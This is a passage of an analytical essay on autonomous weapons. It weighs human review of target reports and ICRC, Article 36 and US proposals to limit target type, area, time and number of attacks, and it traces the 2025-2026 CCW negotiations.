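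| Who checks the reports | Military trucks approved | Civilian trucks approved | Other objects approved | Share that is military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 180 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Reviewer with the same image | 18 | 180 | 0 | 9.1% |
| Reviewer who knows about use | 16.2 | 18 | 0 | 47.4% |
| The same, but approves whatever there is no time to check | 17.4 | 126 | 13.3 | 11.1% |
| The same, but rejects whatever there is no time to check | 5.4 | 6 | 0 | 47.4% |

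A reviewer with the same image does no better than a perfect recogniser, however conscientious they are, because both know only that the object is a truck. Extra information raises the military share more than fivefold, but most of that gain disappears if the reviewer is short of time and lets the unchecked reports through.

So what happens when time runs out matters a great deal. The Patriot crew had, in effect, been trained to fire unless they had a reason not to. This was partly excusable, because a real missile would have hit them while they waited. An operator whose munition is circling over trucks usually faces no such danger. If that operator holds fire, the munition hits fewer military trucks (12.6 fewer of the 18 in the table than with no check at all), which a commander may dislike but can tolerate.

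Information and time are still not enough if a person's orders make the information irrelevant. The pilots in Kherson had both, often following a car for minutes, and still attacked. A soldier in the perimeter might have been fairly sure that a man with a bag was picking plants, but under the captain's version of the rule this made no difference, because crossing the line was the offence. The imagined cat trap had the same defect, since it could read microchips but its rule took no account of what it read.

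Defenders of human control reply that trained people do hold back, even when their orders would let them shoot, and some testimony supports them. A captain who fought in Gaza in 2014 told Breaking the Silence that the unit's officers used their judgement and did not shoot, and agreed that the instructions they gave their soldiers contradicted the rules they had received. A munition set to attack trucks could not depart from its instructions in this way. The captain also remembered receiving a booklet on how to treat civilians before an operation in 2012 but nothing similar in 2014, so the restraint that year came from the officers themselves.

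That protection is real but uneven. A Palestinian who approached this captain's position was safer than one who approached an officer who applied the rule as written, but neither could tell which officer was on duty. The later accounts from the perimeter, where rules differed by unit and commanders had wide discretion, suggest that discretion can also loosen a rule. Days of Palestine, a pro-Palestinian outlet, quoted Captain Yotam Vilk as saying in a British television documentary that soldiers in Gaza had stopped applying the army's standard test of whether a person had the means, intent and ability to do harm. He said suspicion of "a man walking where he's not allowed, aged between 20 and 40" had replaced it.

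Such accounts don't show how often operators call off attacks. A cancelled attack leaves no wreckage and no victim to interview, so investigators will undercount cancellations, just as they undercount strikes on empty vehicles in remote places. Armies could count cancellations more accurately, because drones record what their pilots see. Human Rights Watch has asked governments to keep full flight logs and open them to oversight bodies. If the logs also recorded each cancellation and the reason for it, they would show whether the reviewers had known anything more than the class of the object.

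## Limits on target type, area and time, and what each one prevents

An operator can cancel an attack only while watching it. When a munition searches for targets on its own, the people responsible can limit it only through the instructions they set before launch. Several organisations and governments have proposed rules for these limits.

The longest list of limits comes from the ICRC, which published it in October 2025 and reissued it with a summary that December. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot predict. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places with no civilians or civilian objects. The rules would also limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it attacks. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. If that isn't feasible, the weapon would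 have to destroy or disable itself.

Article 36's 2019 paper proposes rules for target profiles. It would ban profiles of people and profiles that change while the weapon is in use. If a profile fits both civilian and military objects, the paper suggests either banning the weapon wherever the two mix or requiring the user to get civilians out first. For area and duration, it gives no figures and requires only that a commander still be able to make the legal judgements.

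The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The requirement doesn't limit how large an area or how long a time they may choose. If a commander intends a munition to search a whole valley for nine hours, it complies by staying in the valley and stopping after nine hours. The directive separately requires commanders to follow the law of war.

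The table sets out what each proposed limit does about the three kinds of harm.

| Limit | Same-class non-targets | Lookalikes | Bystander harm | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only objects military by nature | Nearly all gone | Fewer, if the profile is distinctive | Little change per attack | Excavators mistaken for tanks; crews who surrender inside |
| No profiles of people | No person is a target | No object passes for a person | No change | People in or beside vehicles |
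| Smaller region | Fewer, if it leaves out civilian traffic | Fewer | Less, if it leaves out busy places | Whatever is inside |
| Shorter time | Fewer arrivals and changes of status | Fewer arrivals and repeated looks | Less, through fewer attacks | Everything present at launch |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | No civilian ones | No civilian ones | No civilian harm | The wounded, those surrendering, friendly forces |
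| Cap on attacks | Fewer hits, same share | Fewer hits, same share | Less in total | The share of attacks that are wrong |
| List of protected places | Safe inside listed places | Safe inside listed places | Less near them, if the list adds a margin | Anything unlisted or on the move |
| Ask an operator when unsure | Almost no change | Fewer | Less, if the operator can see people nearby | Civilian trucks that the software recognises confidently |

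### Limits on the class

Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature leaves almost no civilian objects in the target class, so nobody has to count civilian traffic, as they would if the class were trucks. According to the ICRC, such objects are also typically much easier to tell from civilian ones, so the limit should prevent some civilian objects from being mistaken for targets.

But a limit on target type applies to the class named in the order, while the weapon acts on its target profile. Article 36 describes how the two can differ. Engineers might test a profile based on engine heat only on armoured vehicles, then tell the commander that the weapon targets armoured vehicles. The order would name a class that is military by nature, but the munition would still attack delivery vans, which would now count as lookalikes instead of same-class non-targets. To protect the vans,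 a rule must also cover the profile. Article 36 proposes requiring users to understand everything their profile fits, including objects that are not military objectives. That would require testers to try the profile on civilian vehicles.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. Much of the quoted phrase comes from the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC reasons that no class of people has a stable legal status, because a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds of the weapon's launch. It adds that a swarm of such weapons might keep striking people who were already out of the fight. Depending on how an army used the swarm, this could break the rule against fighting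 so as to leave no survivors.

Article 36's fallback is to allow target profiles of people wherever the user has kept civilians out. This would not protect wounded soldiers. Narrowing the profile to certain people is also dangerous. Article 36 recalls that American officials reportedly counted "military-age" men killed in drone strikes as combatants, and it worries that a target profile could use the same marker. The Israeli sergeant's rule about adult men in the Gaza perimeter used much the same marker.

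A ban on target profiles of people doesn't protect anyone sitting in a vehicle, and its boundary is hard to enforce. States have argued about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person might set them off. A munition set to attack motorcycles would raise a similar problem, because the rider makes up much of a motorcycle's image on camera. The ICRC's wording would probably cover some of these cases, since it applies to how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed.

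The ICRC cites the history of land mines in support of a ban. States first tried to restrict mines through fences, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active, adopting rules in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996. Most then decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The precedent is relevant but imperfect, because many mines stay active for years after the soldiers have gone, whereas a munition that crashes when its battery runs out does not. This history is better evidence that armies fail to maintain fences than that a ten-minute limit would fail.

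### Limits on area, time and the presence of civilians

A smaller region exposes fewer objects to the weapon, and the search formulas show how quickly false attacks fall as a result. It also makes the commander's task more manageable. Article 36 says that the wider the area and the longer the duration, the less detailed the commander's information is likely to be. It concedes that tightening these limits does not in itself produce the information, so somebody still has to find out what is in the smaller region.

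The limit should apply to the area in which the weapon may attack, not to its range. A munition could fly 100 km over several towns with its seeker off and then search two square kilometres of empty hillside. A limit on range would ban that flight but permit a short flight into a nearby market.

The size of the search area alone is also a poor guide to danger. Suppose one square kilometre of a town holds 150 civilian trucks, and 5,000 square kilometres of sea hold 12 merchant ships. A munition set to attack trucks that recognises 90% of them would identify 135 civilian trucks as targets in the town. A munition set to attack warships, with a 1% chance of mistaking a merchant ship for one, would on average identify about 0.1 merchant ships as targets in the sea area. A cap of ten square kilometres would allow the town search but forbid the sea search.

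A cap on the expected number of wrong reports would rank the two correctly, but somebody would have to count the trucks and ships to apply it. A fixed cap on area is attractive because an inspector can check it with a map.

Shortening the search protects vehicles that would have arrived later and objects that would have changed status in the meantime, but not those already there. Both the length of the search and the age of the human judgement behind it need limits, and Article 36 has a rule for each. A ten-minute search at noon complies with a ten-minute limit even if it relies on a count made at six in the morning. In the invented valley, where 20 vehicles arrive each hour, up to 120 uncounted vehicles could be there by noon.

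A time limit also needs a mechanism to enforce it. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user lost control of them. The ICRC asks for a similar mechanism in autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise, with a backup in case it fails.

The most protective limit is to keep the weapon away from civilians and civilian objects altogether. Even if the recogniser is no better than before, its mistakes will then hit rocks, decoys or soldiers. The limit must cover objects as well as people, because the houses and parked trucks in an evacuated village are still civilian objects. The area must also actually be clear of both. Civilians continued to live in the red zone that Russian units declared in Kherson, and to cross the line that the Israeli army drew in Gaza.

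Confining these weapons to places without civilians would rule out their use in most fighting in towns, which may make this the hardest limit for armies to accept. The ICRC asked for two additions to the UN draft in August 2026, one about people and one about objects that are military by nature. Neither would impose this limit.

### Caps, protected places and questions to an operator

A cap on the number of attacks reduces total harm but doesn't change the share of wrong attacks. In the invented large region, where 8.3% of reports are military trucks, twelve attacks would hit eleven wrong objects and one military truck on average. Capping the number at three would reduce those averages to 2.75 wrong objects and 0.25 military trucks.

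The cap is more useful if somebody checks the results before allowing further attacks. An officer who inspects the first burnt-out truck and finds milk churns can stop the operation after one mistake instead of eleven. Article 36 holds that a weapon should not go from attack to attack without a person making a new legal decision. The group is reluctant to set a number, since any number would be somewhat arbitrary.

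The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for setting a numerical limit. It exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The limit applies to each weapon, so an attacker can still fire many of them. Similarly, a cap of one attack per munition would not restrict the use of loitering munitions, because each can attack only once. A useful cap would have to cover the whole operation.

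Armies already keep lists of places they must not hit. Sari mentions NATO's No-Strike List, which staff maintain alongside lists of approved and restricted targets. Programmers could exclude the places on such a list from the search region. A hospital with known coordinates would then be safe from direct attack, and a margin around it would protect people at the gate. The ambulance on its way there would not be protected until it arrived, and the dairy's truck would be protected only while parked at a listed place.

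Software can also carry a list of things to avoid, such as vehicles with a red cross. Besides the problem of unreliable recognition, Article 36 objects that commanders who trust this feature may launch in places they would otherwise have avoided. If the feature prevents 30% of the wrong attacks in each operation but leads commanders to mount twice as many operations, the total number of wrong attacks rises by 40%. Article 36 proposes that commanders estimate civilian harm as if the feature did not exist. It is less worried about simple cases, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire.

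A rule that a weapon must consult its operator when uncertain helps only with the kinds of uncertainty it covers. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to break off or consult its operator when it can't finish within the intended limits. A designer could also require consultation whenever the weapon's recognition score is low. But that score measures how well an object fits the class, and a civilian truck in good light fits the class "truck" very well, so a low-score rule would not trigger a consultation.

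Suppose the software has low confidence in all 20 lookalikes it reports in the large region and in a tenth of the trucks. It would refer about 40 objects to the operator. Like any reviewer with only the same image, the operator could reject the lookalikes but not the civilian trucks.

To protect the civilian trucks, an operator would have to review every truck before the weapon fired on it, and would have to know something about who uses them. The weapon would also need a working radio link. If the enemy jams the link, a munition that needs approval must hold fire, and jamming is often the reason people want autonomous weapons.

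### Pressure to widen the class

Limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature gives the enemy a reason to stop using those objects. Suppose an army uses 20 military trucks, of a kind no civilian owns, to supply its troops, and the rule allows munitions to attack them. If the army moves half the loads into ten civilian pick-ups, in a region with 300 other pick-ups, the munitions can find only half the targets.

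The commander can recover the missing ten by adding pick-ups to the class. This also adds the 300 civilian pick-ups, so only about 3% of the newly included vehicles are targets. The share of targets in the whole class falls from 100% to 6%, but the commander may notice only that the munitions have become useful again.

The target class can also broaden without anyone renaming it. Article 36 notes that a very narrow profile misses targets whose sensor readings don't quite match it. If tank crews cover their vehicles with nets and home-made armour, engineers will want to loosen the tank profile so that the munition finds them again. The order would still limit targets to "tanks", but excavators and farm machinery would be more likely to match the looser profile.

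The ICRC already sees armies broadening the types of target and the situations in which they use autonomous weapons. It doesn't dispute that a pick-up is a lawful target while it is carrying ammunition. Its proposed limit on target type would stop a munition from choosing which pick-up to hit, but an operator could still watch one being loaded and mark it. If the link to the munition is jammed, the operator can't do this. The limit then creates a real military disadvantage, and the enemy gains from having moved into civilian traffic.

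### What it means for a weapon to select a target

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the word "select". Sari argues that selecting a target is a long process of elimination. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff find a candidate, describe it and assess how much it matters to the enemy. Others check the intelligence, review whether the candidate is a lawful target, and then rank it against the rest. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. The same criteria apply to unexpected targets, but the process is faster and less formal.

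When a commander sends a munition to attack trucks in a valley, people have carried out the early stages of targeting for a class of object and a region. The munition then performs the final match. In NATO's procedure, that step matches an object to a file about that same object, but here the munition matches it only to a category. A particular truck can therefore be detected and destroyed without anyone having examined it.

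Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging whether the target is lawful, and picking out the particular person or object. This division helps explain why the type of target matters. People can make most of the legal judgement about tanks in advance, for the entire class, and leave the machine to pick out individual tanks. But the legal judgement about trucks depends on information about each truck, which nobody has gathered.

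Sari points out that the rule of proportionality applies only to attacks directed at military objectives, so the commander has to verify the target first. A commander who weighs the expected civilian losses at launch is therefore assuming that the truck the munition will find is a military objective.

The meaning of "select" could also decide which weapons a treaty covers. The UN expert group's draft of June 2026 describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A government seeking to exempt a munition that hunts trucks could argue that a person did the selecting by naming trucks as the target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks, records that the group's chair put "identify" back into an earlier version and added a paragraph to calm fears that the word would narrow the definition. Sari thinks the argument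 over verbs is misplaced, because people and machines share both identification and selection even in a truly autonomous weapon. He would base the definition on how they divide those tasks.

### The dispute over new rules

Supporters of new limits point out that nobody judges the individual target at the moment of attack. The judgement has to come earlier, and the ICRC argues that a commander can make it only if strict constraints limit what might happen.

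The argument is strong for limiting targets to a class that is military by nature, or the region to one with no civilians or civilian objects, because a judgement made at launch is then likely to be right about whatever the munition finds. It is weaker for limits on area, time and number, which reduce how many trucks the munition can find or hit but don't help the commander determine whose trucks they are. If Sari is right that the duty to verify lasts until someone or something has identified the particular object, even the best advance limits can't fully satisfy that duty.

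Opponents reply that existing law is enough because it already forbids attacks on civilian objects and attacks that strike military and civilian objects without distinction. The ICRC partly agrees. It says a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should already lead states to adopt many of the limits it proposes, but it wants them written down because states disagree about what the law requires.

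In the invented small region, for example, Wood's reading of the law might allow the attack and the ICRC's would not. People who read existing law differently would therefore disagree about whether the attack is legal. A written rule that allowed only targets that are military by nature would settle the question for everyone bound by it.

A fixed rule can also forbid the less harmful option. On a desert road that only an army's requisitioned trucks use, a munition set to attack trucks would endanger hardly any civilians. The rule would still ban it because those trucks are military only by use, and a commander might shell the road instead. Opponents have a good point, but its weight depends on how common such roads are and how reliably commanders can tell them from roads that families also use.

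The other main argument is that autonomous weapons can spare civilians. In 2019 the United Kingdom told the UN expert group that new technology offered "lower-yield and higher-precision" options for fighting in towns, according to Article 36. A smaller warhead reduces harm to bystanders, and better sensors reduce the number of objects mistaken for targets, but neither protects a civilian truck from a weapon that is set to attack trucks and correctly recognises it as one.

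The claim also depends on what the weapon replaces. Wood compares his armed drone with a bomb that would kill everyone in the building, and by that comparison the drone does less harm. The ICRC compares an autonomous weapon with one whose attack a person can still call off. It says the law may already require the attacker to use the second kind if it is available and would do less harm.

Governments have argued about such limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. According to a United Nations (2025) meeting report, the expert group's task was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's December 2025 working draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), stated that countries should keep the effects of these weapons under control.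 It listed limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" among the means of doing so, but gave no figures.

That draft also restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft no longer had this restriction, and in August the ICRC noted its absence and asked for it to be restored. The July draft also didn't ban targeting people. It did prohibit using such weapons where the user can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and it called for human judgement and control and for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 governments that were ready to negotiate from the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

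The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

A conference of the convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide on those talks. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that it could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes it to Russia alone. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc, but without that mandate it is unclear whether the result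 will be binding.

If the talks build on the July draft, much will depend on how each government reads its general prohibition. A government that follows the ICRC would conclude that a munition set to attack trucks should not be used in a valley with civilian traffic, because the user can't anticipate which trucks it will hit. Another government might say that its commander anticipated the effects, expected one civilian truck for every three military ones, and judged that acceptable. Restoring the rule that limits targets to objects that are military by nature would rule out the second reading for trucks that are military only by use.
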